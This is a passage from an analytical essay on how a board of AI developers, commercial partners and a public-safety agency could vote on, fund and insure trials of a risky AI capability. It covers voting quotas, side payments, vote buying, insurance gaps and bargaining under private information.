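A party that understands the problem can correct for it by considering only the case in which its decision matters. When any party can act alone, it should assume that all the others have decided against acting. If the initiative's value is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each of two such parties should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate exceeds about 1. A party that can block an initiative should instead let it proceed even if it looks somewhat harmful. Members vote against their own tests in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model for the same reason.

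Such caution helps, but it cannot replace pooling. Suppose any of the five board members with the 70% tests can deploy alone. If each follows its own test, they deploy a dangerous capability 83% of the time. If they allow for the curse, this falls to 49%, still three times the rate under majority voting. Their chance of refusing a good capability also rises, from 0.2% to 18%.

Parties can also agree to let someone else decide. An earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), describes a hypothetical norm under which only the tallest person able to act may do so. Although height has nothing to do with judgement, with five parties this norm does almost as well as the more complicated statistical correction. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas prefer that parties defer to existing laws and institutions, which can correct individual errors and are more likely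 to be accepted. A board that votes by majority would be one such institution, but only if its members comply with its decisions.

The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record does not support a general rule against acting alone, which Bostrom and his co-authors concede. The objection is strongest where groups are too cautious. Suppose all five parties in the normal-error model underestimate every initiative by 1. An initiative worth +1 would then go ahead 50% of the time under majority rule, but 97% of the time if any one party could act alone. An initiative worth −1 would still go ahead only 11% of the time if any one party could act alone. Unilateral action can therefore correct a shared bias towards refusal. AI developers who profit from a release are more likely to share the opposite bias, which would make the curse worse than the table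 suggests.

### Choosing a quota by the cost of each mistake

The best quota for the board with the 70% tests depends on how many times worse it is to deploy a dangerous capability than to refuse a good one. The board should deploy only when the odds that the capability is good exceed that number. A starting belief of 50% puts the odds at 1 to 1. Each favourable test multiplies them by 7/3, and each unfavourable test divides them by 7/3. If members vote according to their tests, the results are as follows.

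| Yes votes needed | Deploys a dangerous capability | Refuses a good capability | Cost ratio for which this quota is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 0.2% | 0.014 to 0.08 |
| 2 | 47% | 3% | 0.08 to 0.43 |
| 3 | 16% | 16% | 0.43 to 2.3 |
| 4 | 3% | 47% | 2.3 to 12.7 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 83% | 12.7 to 69 |

Within each range, members also have no reason to vote against their own test results. Unanimity failed in the earlier example because the board required it when deploying a dangerous capability and refusing a good one were equally bad. If deploying a dangerous capability is instead 30 times as bad, a member whose test is unfavourable is right to vote no even when the other four vote yes.

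Majority rule therefore suits decisions where the harm is limited and the board can reverse it, such as giving a few selected firms access to a capability. Unanimity suits decisions that could cause severe or permanent harm. Letting any one member deploy makes sense only when wrongly refusing would do far more harm than wrongly deploying, as it might for an urgent security fix that carries little risk.

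Even where unanimity is the best quota, it may be only slightly better than refusing every proposal without a vote. At a cost ratio of 30, the average loss per decision is 0.45 times the cost of refusing a good capability under unanimity, compared with 0.50 times if the board refuses everything. Above a ratio of 69, the board should refuse even if all five tests are favourable, and only more or better tests could justify deployment.

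These ranges depend on the starting belief. If the capability is 75% likely to be good before anyone tests it, as on the earlier example board, each ratio in the table triples. Requiring three votes is then best for ratios between about 1.3 and 7, and requiring unanimity is best only for ratios between about 38 and 207.

Members will disagree about the ratio if deploying a dangerous capability and refusing a good one harm them to different degrees. Suppose a public agency and a developer both start with a 50% belief that a capability is dangerous. For the agency, deploying a dangerous capability is 20 times as bad as refusing a good one, while for the developer the two mistakes are equally bad. The agency will want all five tests to be favourable, and the developer will be satisfied with three. They can share every test result and still vote differently when one or two are unfavourable.

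## How side payments change the outcome under each voting rule

When members have shared all their evidence and still disagree, those who expect to gain from a trial can offer to pay the others. The example board has a developer A, a commercial partner B and a public-safety member C. The unanimity rule prevented a trial worth 6.212 per unit of time to the three members together, compared with 3 from the safe option. C would have lost 0.052 from that trial and A would have gained 2.755, so A could have covered C's loss many times over.

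### Payments as a tax with a cap

Anesi and Bowen add payments to their committee model in the form of a tax. The board collects a share τ of every member's benefits and divides the proceeds among the members. Suppose a success is worth *r* to one member and *R* to the whole board, and that this member receives a fraction *x* of the proceeds. During a trial, the member's expected payoff per unit of time is:

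αγ[(1 − τ)r + τxR]

Under the safe option, a member's payoff is (1 − τ)*s* + τ*xS*, where *S* is the board's total safe payoff. A proposal now specifies the tax rate τ, each member's share *x* of the proceeds, and whether to run the trial or take the safe option. All three stay in force until enough members vote for something else.

The tax rate cannot exceed a cap, called the transferable share, which the board cannot change. The cap may exist because of a legal limit, or because members can observe or hand over only part of their benefits. For example, a developer can share revenue from a model but not the reputation it gains from releasing it.

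### When members can transfer everything

With a cap of 100%, the board reaches the group's best stopping point under any voting rule (Proposition 2). The result assumes that the board meets frequently and that its agreements are renegotiation-proof, meaning members can never switch to another equilibrium that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

A member who receives a fixed fraction of the total wants the total to be as large as possible, so it no longer matters that A values a success more than C does. The board can also punish a member who departs from the plan. In the proof for rules without a veto player, that member receives nothing from then on and the others divide everything equally. The others have no reason to stop punishing, because the trial still follows the best plan and they lose nothing.

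The best plan for the example board has a total payoff of 6.22. Under unanimity, each member can insist on at least its safe payoff of 1, which leaves 3.22 to divide. Majority rule doesn't guarantee members that minimum. Anesi and Bowen's proof holds for every division of the total, including one that leaves C with nothing.

### Governing coalitions without a veto player

Members of a real board could transfer only part of their benefits. By Proposition 3, if no member has a veto and the board meets often enough, any transfer cap above zero allows the board to stop at the best point.

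The proof relies on coalitions that include every member except one. Under majority rule on the example board, these are A and B, A and C, and B and C. Each has enough votes to govern, and no member belongs to all of them. Whoever proposes first at the first meeting forms a coalition, which starts the trial, taxes everyone at the maximum rate and splits the proceeds equally between its two members. If anyone breaks this plan, the first proposer at the next meeting forms a new coalition, which may leave out a member of the old one. In equilibrium no one breaks the plan, so the first coalition stays in place.

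Suppose A and B govern and the belief has fallen to 0.3. B would prefer the safe option, and C would vote with B to stop. But if they did, the first proposer at the next meeting would restart the trial with a new coalition. B would get the safe payoff for only one short interval and might lose its share of the proceeds, so it lets the trial continue. A stops at 2/9 because of the same risk, although it would like to go on.

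With a transferable share of 10%, the members' payoffs depend on who governs.

| Governing coalition | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3.683 | 1.676 | 0.864 | 6.223 |
| A and C | 3.683 | 1.365 | 1.175 | 6.223 |
| B and C | 3.372 | 1.676 | 1.175 | 6.223 |

If A and B govern, payments make C worse off. C would have received 0.974 from the majority's trial without payments and 1 from the safe option, but with payments it pays the tax and gets nothing back. If each member is equally likely to propose first, C receives 1.071 on average, but it has no protection when A and B govern.

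Proposition 3 shows that an efficient equilibrium exists, but not that a board would reach it. Anesi and Bowen acknowledge other renegotiation-proof equilibria in which the board misses the best stopping point. They suggest that members might settle on the efficient one because it stands out, but they do not test this.

The result also requires frequent meetings. A member who breaks the plan gains until the next meeting, so longer intervals make a breach more tempting. A small transferable share also makes the penalty lighter. Anesi and Bowen leave infrequent meetings to future research. For an AI board, the hardest requirement to meet may be the tax, since two companies would need the power to tax a public agency that had voted against them.

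### What each veto player must agree to

A coalition cannot leave out a veto player, so the threat of exclusion no longer works. The board must give every veto player a reason to start the trial and a reason to stop it. When the example board requires unanimity, C is the obstacle to starting the trial and A is the obstacle to stopping it.

A trial that runs to the group's stopping point of 2/9 is worth 0.743 × 1.25 + 0.031 = 0.960 to C, which is 0.040 less than the safe option's payoff of 1. If C received all the proceeds of the tax, its payoff would be 0.960(1 − τ) + 6.223τ, where τ is the transferable share. This would equal the safe option's payoff when τ is about 0.8%.

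The formula for the length of the trial in Anesi and Bowen's 2018 draft omits the starting odds, so it holds only for a starting belief of 1/2. On the example board, the formula would give C a shortfall of 0.006. The draft's concluding remarks also swap the results for rules with and without veto players, but the abstract of the published version states them correctly.

Stopping is harder to arrange. At a belief of 2/9, A expects (2/9) × 5 = 10/9 per unit of time from a trial that never ends, compared with 1 from the safe option. A can secure the 10/9 by vetoing every proposal to stop. The board can do two things to change A's mind. While the trial runs, it can tax A and give it none of the proceeds, which lowers A's payoff from continuing to (10/9)(1 − τ). After the trial, it can give A all the proceeds, which raises A's payoff from the safe option to 1 − τ + 3τ. A can then agree to stop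 only if:

1 + 2τ ≥ (10/9)(1 − τ)

The smallest share that satisfies this is τ = 1/28, or about 3.6%. If the board collected no tax during the trial, it would need a share of 1/18, or about 5.6%.

The payments must go to C during the trial, to win its consent to start, and to A afterwards, to win its consent to stop. With a share of 1/28 and all the proceeds paid this way, the trial would be worth 3.616 to A, 1.463 to B and 1.144 to C, so each would do better than under the safe option.

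| Rule | Consent that payments must win | Transferable share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | None from any particular member | Any share above zero |
| Veto for C | C's, to start | At least 0.8% |
| Veto for A | A's, to stop | At least 3.6% |
| Unanimity | C's to start and A's to stop | At least 3.6% |

Under the three rules with a veto, the board needs at least these shares and may need more. The calculation for A assumes that A's best alternative is to keep the trial running forever on the existing terms. If A could instead refuse to stop at 2/9, continue to its preferred stopping point and then collect its ordinary safe payoff untaxed, the board would need a transferable share of nearly 10% to win A's consent to stop at 2/9.

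Anesi and Bowen prove a general result (Proposition 4) that if the most reluctant veto player would lose from the best trial, or the most eager one would refuse to end it, there is a minimum transferable share below which no equilibrium reaches the best stopping point. No single figure below 100% is enough for every board. For example, when one member decides everything, any cap below 100% leaves that member's preferences different from the group's, except by coincidence. If A alone made the decisions for the example board and could transfer 50%, A would still run the trial down to 0.18 instead of 0.22.

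### A single payment at the start

Anesi and Bowen conclude that veto rights are a bigger obstacle than limits on redistribution. Their conclusion is about whether a board can reach the exact best stopping point, but on the example board the group loses very little by stopping close to it. The group loses 3.22 per unit of time if C refuses to start, and 0.011 if C agrees and A then runs the trial down to 1/9.

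Anesi and Bowen's model does not include one-off payments, but their effect is simple to work out. Under unanimity, suppose A pays C 0.053 in advance and everyone expects A to continue to 1/9. C's payoff rises to slightly more than 1, so C votes to start. The total payoff is 6.212, compared with 6.203 under majority rule without payments, and no member does worse than under the safe option. The group can therefore do better when C has a veto and A can pay C than when C is outvoted.

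C would require a much larger payment if A earned money even from a bad capability and so never wanted to stop. C would also have to predict correctly how long A would continue, because C could not ask for more after voting.

### Promises to pay later

A developer with little cash might prefer to pay C out of future revenue, but whether C can rely on those payments depends partly on the voting rule. In Anesi and Bowen's model, the division of the proceeds is part of the status quo, so under unanimity A cannot cut C's share without C's consent, while under majority rule A and B can cut it at any meeting. A veto therefore protects the payments that could persuade C to agree to a trial, although it also makes a trial harder to start.

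The timing of a payment affects A's incentives too. Suppose A wants to cover C's shortfall of 0.040 for a trial that ends at 2/9. A could pay C in advance, after each success, or only if the trial fails.

| When A pays | Amount | A's payoff at 2/9 from continuing forever | A's payoff at 2/9 from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| In advance | 0.040 once | 1.11 | 1 |
| After each success | 0.054 each time | 1.10 | 1 |
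| When the trial ends without a success | 1.32 once | 1.11 | −0.32 |

Compensating C for a failed trial would be a mistake on this board. A would owe C 1.32 as soon as it agreed to stop, so it would have a strong reason to continue a failing trial. A payment after each success helps slightly, because it makes continuing less attractive to A.

Lazrak and Zhang (2025), in *Unlocking Democratic Efficiency*, study promises that depend on the result of a vote. In their model, proposals benefit the group as a whole, and any set of members can coordinate on new promises before the vote. Promises are stable if no set of members can make all of its own members better off by doing so. Stable promises always exist in the model, and they always lead the committee to pass the proposal, however many votes are required.

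In the opening example of wider access, the developer stood to gain $6 million and the cloud provider $2 million, while the agency stood to lose $3 million. Under unanimity, the developer and the cloud provider would have to promise the agency $3 million to cover its loss.

Under majority rule, the proposal already has two votes, but the agency could offer the provider $2.5 million to vote no. To prevent this, the developer has to promise $1 million to the provider or the agency. If the provider receives it, its gain rises to $3 million, the most the agency would pay to change its vote. If the agency receives it, its loss falls to $2 million, equal to the provider's gain. Access widens under both rules, but the agency loses $2 million to $3 million under majority and nothing under unanimity.

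Lazrak and Zhang assume that members can enforce promises and that nobody withdraws one without the recipient's consent. If members can withdraw promises freely, there may be no stable outcome. Companies that sign a contract under one country's law can meet both conditions more easily than governments that make a political agreement.

### Buying votes for almost nothing

Payments can also help a member pass a proposal that harms the group. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows how an outsider can buy a committee's decision at almost no cost, even if every voter opposes it. A member who is one vote short can use the same method.

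Suppose the trial on the example board has reached a belief of 2/9, and the board votes once, by majority, on whether to stop or to extend the trial to 1/9. The extension would raise A's payoff from 1 to 1.281. It would lower B's to 0.742 and C's to 0.607, so the group would lose 0.369. A needs one more vote, so it offers B and C 0.001 each for a vote to extend, plus full compensation for the member's loss if that member's vote is decisive.

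| B's payoff | If C votes to stop | If C votes to extend |
|---|---|---|
| B votes to stop | 1 | 0.742 |
| B votes to extend | 1.001 | 0.743 |

Whatever C does, B is better off by 0.001 if it votes to extend. The same is true for C, so both vote to extend. Neither vote is decisive, because A would have a majority without it. A keeps its promise and pays 0.002 in total, while B and C together lose 0.649.

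If the extension needed all three votes, every yes vote would be decisive and A would have to pay the full compensation of 0.651. A would gain only 0.281, so the plan would fail. Dal Bó finds that the method works for any quota short of unanimity. This is an argument for requiring unanimity, separate from any based on evidence or learning.

The published version, *Bribing Voters* (2007), identifies a key condition, that the buyer can reward decisive votes differently from others. Secret ballots remove that ability, because A cannot tell how each member voted. A can still offer payments that depend on the board's decision, but these must compensate members in full. That raises the price but does not always prevent the harm. For example, A could win B's vote with an ordinary payment of about 0.258 and still come out slightly ahead, while C would lose 0.393.

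Secret voting can make it easier to buy the votes of members who answer to someone else. An agency head whose government can see a reckless vote may lose the job over it, which makes the vote more expensive to buy. Dal Bó concludes that votes should be secret when members care mainly about the decision itself, and public when they care more about how others judge their votes. He also considers letting members decide, in a secret vote beforehand, whether the main vote must be unanimous. Harmful deals can still succeed unless any single member can require unanimity. On an AI board, that would give every member a veto, with the difficulties a veto causes at the start of a trial.

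Some evidence suggests that influence can be cheap. Dal Bó cites US data in which certain interest groups received benefits worth around 10,000 times what they had spent on politics. The ratio is consistent with his theory, but it would also be high if the groups would have received most of those benefits anyway.

Competition between buyers changes the result. *Vote Buying* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2008) models two parties that take turns bidding for votes and cannot lower their bids. One version of the model allows only promises that the winner must honour after the election, while the other allows binding upfront payments for control of a vote.

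In one example, two of three voters prefer party X, by 3.1 and 2.1, and the third prefers party Y by 5.1. Winning is worth 2.2 to X and 4.2 to Y, and bids must be whole numbers. If the parties can only make promises, X wins. In the most plausible course of bidding, X ends by promising 2 to the voter who prefers it by 2.1, and Y would have to promise that voter 5 to win, which is more than the 4.2 that winning is worth to Y. With advance payments, Y wins by offering 1 per vote, because X knows that Y would outbid it.

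Advance payments therefore favour the buyer with the most at stake, whatever the voters want. Promises give some weight to voters' preferences, but the money goes to voters near the middle. On the example board, it would go to B rather than C, the member with the most to fear. Dekel and colleagues find that either kind of payment can lead to the option with the lower total payoff. In their example, advance payments happen to lead to the better option, Y, whose victory is worth 1.9 more than X's to the voters and parties combined.

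### What AI companies and governments could pay with

Most countries forbid public officials from accepting money for their votes. Members of an AI board could still openly attach benefits to a proposal, so that the benefits take effect only if it passes. Lazrak and Zhang interpret amendments to bills in the US Congress this way. The form of the benefit matters because some benefits lose their value when the trial ends.

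| Form of payment | When it is worth something | Consent it could help to win |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the capability | While the trial runs, if the capability is good | C's, to start |
| Share of revenue | While the capability earns money | C's, to start |
| Computing power | Whether or not the trial continues | A's to stop, or C's to start |
| Insurance | After an incident | C's to start, if it fears harm |

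Access to the model may be the cheapest side payment for a developer to offer. For instance, a public agency could use a bug-finding model to repair government software. If this raised the value C places on a success from 1.25 to 1.32, C would accept a trial under unanimity even if it expected A to continue to 1/9. The agency would have to keep the model secure, since every additional user is another route to misuse.

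A share of revenue would have the same effect on C's vote, but it would also give C, the safety member, a financial interest in continuing. If the payments raised the value of a success to C from 1.25 to 2, C would want to stop at a belief of 1/3, the same as B, instead of 2/3. A board that values an independent safety vote should therefore keep such payments small or pay a fixed sum in advance.

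A can be persuaded to stop the trial with computing power, because it could use that to develop something else, but not with access or revenue from the trial. On the example board, B and C would have to provide computing power worth at least 0.111 per unit of time, the difference between A's 10/9 and 1. That could be worthwhile for them, since together they would lose 0.651 if the trial were extended from 2/9 to 1/9. But A could exploit the arrangement by proposing trials just to receive computing power for ending them. The board could limit this by fixing the amount before the trial starts.

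Insurance suits trials in which the evidence comes from incidents, because C receives the money when it suffers the harm. If a severe incident could bankrupt A, insurance is also more reliable than A's own promise to pay, provided the insurer can pay. It does not cover the 0.040 that C loses in the example, because that loss comes from giving up the safe payoff rather than from an incident. It also does not help with harm that money cannot compensate.

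Governments can make side payments by linking two agreements. Anesi and Bowen give the example of the Paris climate agreement and the Green Climate Fund, which helps developing countries pay for climate measures. An agreement on AI trials could similarly offer access to models, computing power or a share of revenue to countries without leading AI companies, in return for their consent. If those countries had no veto, the others could later reduce the benefits by majority vote, as A and B can with C's share.

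## How safety costs decide whether compensation can be agreed

In the examples so far, member C loses from a trial only because the capability gives it a slightly lower payoff than the safe option does. A public-safety member would probably worry more about harm, such as the cost of cleaning up after attacks. That harm is a safety cost, and the other members must also compensate C for it to get C's consent.

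### The condition for a payment that everyone accepts

The members can agree on compensation only if the others gain at least as much as the harmed member loses, and only if they can hand over enough of those gains. Suppose a trial gives a paying member an average payoff of *b*, compared with *s* from the safe option, and the transferable share is τ. That member can hand over at most τ*b*, and will agree to hand over at most *b* − *s*. If *L* is the harmed member's loss, compensation is possible when:

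sum over the paying members of min(τb, b − s) ≥ L

Now suppose that C bears harm of *c* per unit of time whenever the capability is in use, including after a success. The harm figures, like the example board's other numbers, are invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example still ends the trial at a belief of 2/9 and omits A's price for agreeing to stop there.

The capability is in use 96.9% of the time on average, with later periods discounted. C's payoff from the trial was already 0.040 below its payoff from the safe option, so C now needs 0.040 + 0.969*c* in compensation. The trial is worth 3.747 to A and 1.517 to B, compared with 1 each from the safe option.

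| Transferable share | Most that A can pay | Most that B can pay | Highest harm *c* they can compensate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.375 | 0.152 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 1.124 | 0.455 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.873 | 0.517 | 2.42 |
| 73% or more | 2.747 | 0.517 | 3.3 |

Without any harm, a share of 0.8% was enough to win C's consent to start. With harm of 0.5 per unit of time, half of C's safe payoff, the share must be about 10%. Once the share passes 34%, B contributes no more, because a larger contribution would make the safe option better for B. A and B have no gains left to offer once A gives up 73% of its benefits and the two together give up 62% of theirs, so a higher share would not help.

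When harm exceeds that limit, C's veto prevents a trial that would make the board as a whole worse off. If *c* is 4 and the board decides by majority without payments, A and B run the trial down to B's stopping point of 1/3. Together they gain 3.23, while C loses 3.78. Under unanimity they would have to pay C more than they gain, so they would give up the trial.

A board could also respond to harm by ending the trial sooner. The group's best stopping point rises from 0.22 without harm to 0.32 when *c* is 1 and 0.62 when *c* is 3.3. If the trial were short enough, the board as a whole could gain a little even with *c* as high as 4. But this again depends on a promise to stop that A would have reason to break.

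### Spending on precautions

A can spend money to prevent harm to C instead of compensating C for it, for example by monitoring users or by warning software makers before giving outsiders access. This lowers the payment C needs, but it also lowers A's benefits, which are the main source of the payment.

Suppose *c* is 2 and the transferable share is 30%. C needs 1.979, but A and B can pay only 1.579, so there is no trial. The table compares three precautions A might take and their costs per unit of time while the capability is in use.

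| Cost of the precaution | Harm that remains | Payment C needs | Most that A and B can pay | Result | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.979 | 1.579 | No trial | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.010 | 1.434 | Trial | 4.77 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.204 | 1.288 | Trial | 4.09 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.494 | 0.997 | No trial | 3 |

The precaution that costs 1 prevents only 0.8 of harm, but because A and B cannot pay C freely, it makes possible a trial that C would otherwise veto. If they could pay C freely, the board would do better without the precaution, with a total payoff of 4.28. At a transferable share of 30%, a precaution brings agreement closer whenever each unit of spending prevents more than 0.3 of harm, but it raises the total payoff of a given trial only if each unit prevents more than 1.

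A board that cannot move much money between its members may therefore have good reason to buy more safety than a simple comparison of costs and benefits would justify. But the precaution that costs 2 is too expensive even for such a board, because it prevents only 0.25 of harm per unit spent and increases the shortfall from 0.40 to 0.50.

The calculation assumes that A pays for precautions with money it could otherwise share. If A instead uses something it could not hand over, such as its own engineers' time, the fund for C does not shrink, and any reduction in harm makes agreement easier to reach.

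### Harm larger than the payer's assets

A steady harm of *c* per unit of time is easier to compensate than a rare disaster. Suppose a trial has a 5% chance of causing an accident that costs party C 100, so the expected harm is 5. Party A promises to pay for the damage but owns only 10, so its promise is worth 5% of 10, or 0.5, which is one-tenth of the expected harm.

The table compares this promise with three other arrangements, on the assumption that insurers charge only the expected cost of claims. It leaves out anything more that C might recover from A.

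| Arrangement | What A pays | Expected value to C | C's net loss if the accident happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to pay afterwards | 10 after an accident | 0.5 | 90 |
| Payment in advance | 5 now | 5 | 95 |
| Insurance with a limit of 50 | 2.5 now | 2.5 | 50 |
| Full insurance | 5 now | 5 | 0 |

An advance payment of 5 compensates C on average, and A can afford it. But if an accident happens, C still loses 95, which a large government might survive and a small agency might not. Full insurance costs A the same and removes that loss, as long as the insurer can pay. If the chance of an accident were 20%, the expected harm would be 20, and A could not afford either full insurance or a large enough advance payment.

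The arrangements also differ in how much reason they give A to be careful. Suppose A could spend 1 on a precaution that cuts the chance of an accident from 5% to 2%, which would reduce the expected harm by 3. If A has only promised to pay afterwards, the precaution saves it 3% of 10, or 0.3, so A will not take it. If A has already paid a fixed sum in advance, the precaution saves it nothing. An insurer that can check whether A has taken the precaution would lower the premium by 3, so A would take it. C could get the same result by inspecting A's precautions and making the advance payment depend on them.

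### What insurers will cover

Insurers quoted in *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, say the biggest AI companies could face liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. The reinsurer Munich Re sells up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. That would pay at most 0.5% of a $10 billion loss, far less than the one-tenth that A could pay in the example. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the largest companies would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

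Those companies can pay for many accidents themselves, but losses from a disaster could exceed both their assets and the insurance available. In the filing for its stock-market listing, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) places the limit of private insurance somewhat higher than current policies suggest. Losses in the low tens of billions would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity, but larger losses, such as those from a collapse of critical infrastructure, would be almost impossible to insure.

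Much of the difficulty comes from so many customers depending on the same few models. AI Central's *The coverage gap* includes remarks to the Financial Times by Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who thinks that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but cannot price a fault in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects 10 and will almost never see more than 20, so it can hold enough money to pay 20. If all the firms use one model with a 1% chance of a serious flaw, the insurer still expects 10 claims, but it will face either none or 1,000.

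A trial of a new capability also fits poorly with the usual tests of what is insurable. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists criteria that require, among other things, that losses happen by chance and that insurers can assess their probability and severity. A board runs a trial because nobody yet knows how likely or severe the harm is. And if attackers use a bug-finding model to break into computers, their crimes are not chance events. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes criminal misuse as a risk that insurers will always struggle to control or price.

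C should also be wary of relying on a developer's ordinary liability policy. In December 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reported that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far. Most of this cover is "silent", meaning the policy neither includes nor excludes AI. Insurers have since begun to remove it. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* notes that standard forms excluding injury and damage caused by generative AI took effect in January 2026. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

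Policies written for AI can leave gaps as well. Some cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others exclude systems whose behaviour the customer cannot explain. A board that moves a trial to its next stage, with a newer model or more users, could therefore lose the cover that C's consent depended on. The board can prevent this by requiring proof of insurance before each stage.

Even a small policy can be useful if the insurer tests the model before selling cover. Insurers often simulate how frequently a model makes errors, which gives C an assessment from an outsider who loses money if the assessment is wrong. David Sacks has suggested that insurers could in some cases deny cover to company directors after a safety problem reported under the White House accord. That would give directors a personal reason to fix safety problems early, but it might also discourage them from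 reporting problems.

Some people in the industry want the US government to cover losses that private insurers will not. This backstop would pay victims even if the developer went bankrupt. But if C is a public agency, the government would be compensating itself with taxpayers' money. The developer would also have less reason to pay for precautions unless it were charged a premium.

### Harm to people without a seat

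Unanimity protects only the people who have a vote. Suppose C bears harm of 1.5 per unit of time, and people outside the board bear another 2.5. With a transferable share of 30%, A and B can compensate C, and all three vote for the trial. The members gain 1.77 in total, but the outsiders lose 2.42, so the trial does more harm than good overall.

Giving C responsibility for the outsiders helps only if C counts their losses as its own when it votes. Even then, a payment to a public agency may go into its budget and never reach the people who were harmed, so the board has to decide separately who receives the money.

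The amount of compensation for the region around Switzerland's planned nuclear-waste repository is still being negotiated. German stakeholders, as well as Swiss cantons and municipalities, helped draft the 2017 guidelines for the negotiations, according to swissnuclear's *Settlements and compensation*. The guidelines are not legally binding. An AI board could likewise consult outsiders about compensation without giving them a vote on the trial itself.

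Under liability law, outsiders whom the board has overlooked can sue if they are harmed. In the United States, a 1996 law largely shielded websites and social networks from liability for what their users posted. A Moody's Analytics report cited by Hindustan Times suggests that AI companies may get less protection, since their models help create the content. A developer that expects to pay outsiders' damages will take them into account before it proposes a trial, but only up to the value of its assets and insurance. Victims also have to prove who caused the harm, which may be difficult after an attack by an unknown criminal.

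### Costs that only the harmed member knows

So far, everyone has known how much C would lose. In practice, only C may know how much it would lose in an attack, and only A may know how much it would earn from the trial. C then has a reason to exaggerate its loss, and A has a reason to understate its gain. Sharing evidence before the vote helps members who want the same outcome, but it does not remove the temptation for A and C to mislead each other about these amounts.

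In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) prove that when a buyer and a seller bargain over one object, no procedure can guarantee a deal in exactly those cases where the buyer's gain exceeds the seller's cost. Here, A is the buyer, C is the seller, and C's consent is the object. The result holds if both sides can refuse to take part, no outsider adds money, and the two sides' private values are independent and have overlapping ranges.

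Suppose C's cost and A's gain are each equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $10 million. One way to encourage honesty is to have A pay the cost that C states and C receive the gain that A states whenever the gain is larger, because neither can then improve its own price by lying. If the gain is $6 million and the cost is $4 million, A pays $4 million and C receives $6 million, so somebody else must provide the other $2 million. Averaged over all cases, including those without a deal, this subsidy is $1.67 million, which equals the expected gain from making the right decision. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no procedure can achieve the same result with a smaller subsidy.

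Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure leads to a deal only if A's gain exceeds C's cost by at least $2.5 million. A and C can achieve this with a game that Chatterjee and Samuelson studied. Both name a price at the same time, and if A offers more than C asks, they settle halfway between the two prices. In one equilibrium, C asks for two-thirds of its cost plus $2.5 million, and A offers two-thirds of its gain plus $0.83 million. If C's cost is $4 million and A's gain is $6 million, C asks for $5.17 million and A offers $4.83 million, so they don't reach a deal, even though the trial would have produced a net gain of $2 million.

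A and C miss 44% of worthwhile trials in this way, but these are the trials with the least to gain. Schottmüller (2023) calculates in *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade* that the best procedure for the same example still achieves 27/32, or 84%, of the possible gains. The loss can be larger because the same game has other equilibria, some of which achieve no gains.

A fixed price is simpler. If the board sets compensation at $5 million and lets A and C each accept or refuse, they achieve 75% of the possible gains in this example. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that the parties need not lose more than half of the possible gains to private information when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

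The members may do better if they know less about their own positions. Suppose A knows only whether its gain is above $3.33 million, and C knows only whether its cost is below $6.67 million. With a fixed price of $5 million, they achieve 89% of the possible gains, because each has less private information to exploit. Schottmüller finds that dividing the values into four suitable bands raises this to 97.5%. A board could apply this by fixing the price before its members study their own costs in detail, but a safety agency is unlikely to agree to remain uninformed about the harm it might face.

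If everyone knows that C's cost is at most $3 million and A's gain is at least $5 million, A can pay C $3 million and the trial always goes ahead. Private information is a problem only when nobody can be sure that the trial is worthwhile. On an AI board, the parties' private values may also be correlated, since whatever makes a capability dangerous for C may show up in A's own tests. Schottmüller notes that in such cases the right procedure can in theory remove the loss from private information entirely.

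Myerson and Satterthwaite's result depends on the right to refuse. They cite earlier work by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet showing that the right decision is possible without a subsidy if members cannot opt out, although some members may then expect to lose. A veto over a trial is a right to refuse, so it protects C but also blocks some worthwhile trials. Majority rule removes C's protection, but it does not by itself produce the right decision, because A and B do not need to find out what C would lose.

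The problem gets worse when many people have a veto. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) shows that the chance of agreement can fall towards zero as a group grows, even when everyone knows the project is worthwhile.

Suppose a developer needs the consent of 1,000 organisations for a trial and would gain $600,000 per organisation from it. Half of the organisations would lose nothing and half would lose $1 million, and each knows only its own loss. The average loss is $500,000, so the trial is worthwhile. But each organisation can claim that it would lose $1 million with almost no effect on whether the trial goes ahead. To win everyone's consent, the developer would have to pay each organisation nearly $1 million, which is more than it gains. A small board that represents the organisations avoids this problem, but only by accepting compensation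 on behalf of members who might have refused it.

Side payments can also cause delay. Harstad (2007), in *Harmonization and Side Payments in Political Cooperation*, studies governments that hold out in negotiations to show that they are not eager for a deal. Side payments give them more to gain by holding out. Suppose C's cost is either 0.5 or 1.5, and A offers 1 for immediate consent or 1.5 for consent later. If C's cost is 0.5, it gains 0.5 by agreeing now and 1 from the later deal, before discounting. It will agree now only if the delay at least halves the value of the later deal, which takes 0.69 units of time at the example board's discount rate. If C's cost is 1.5, it has to wait that long to be believed, and by then the trial has lost half its value.

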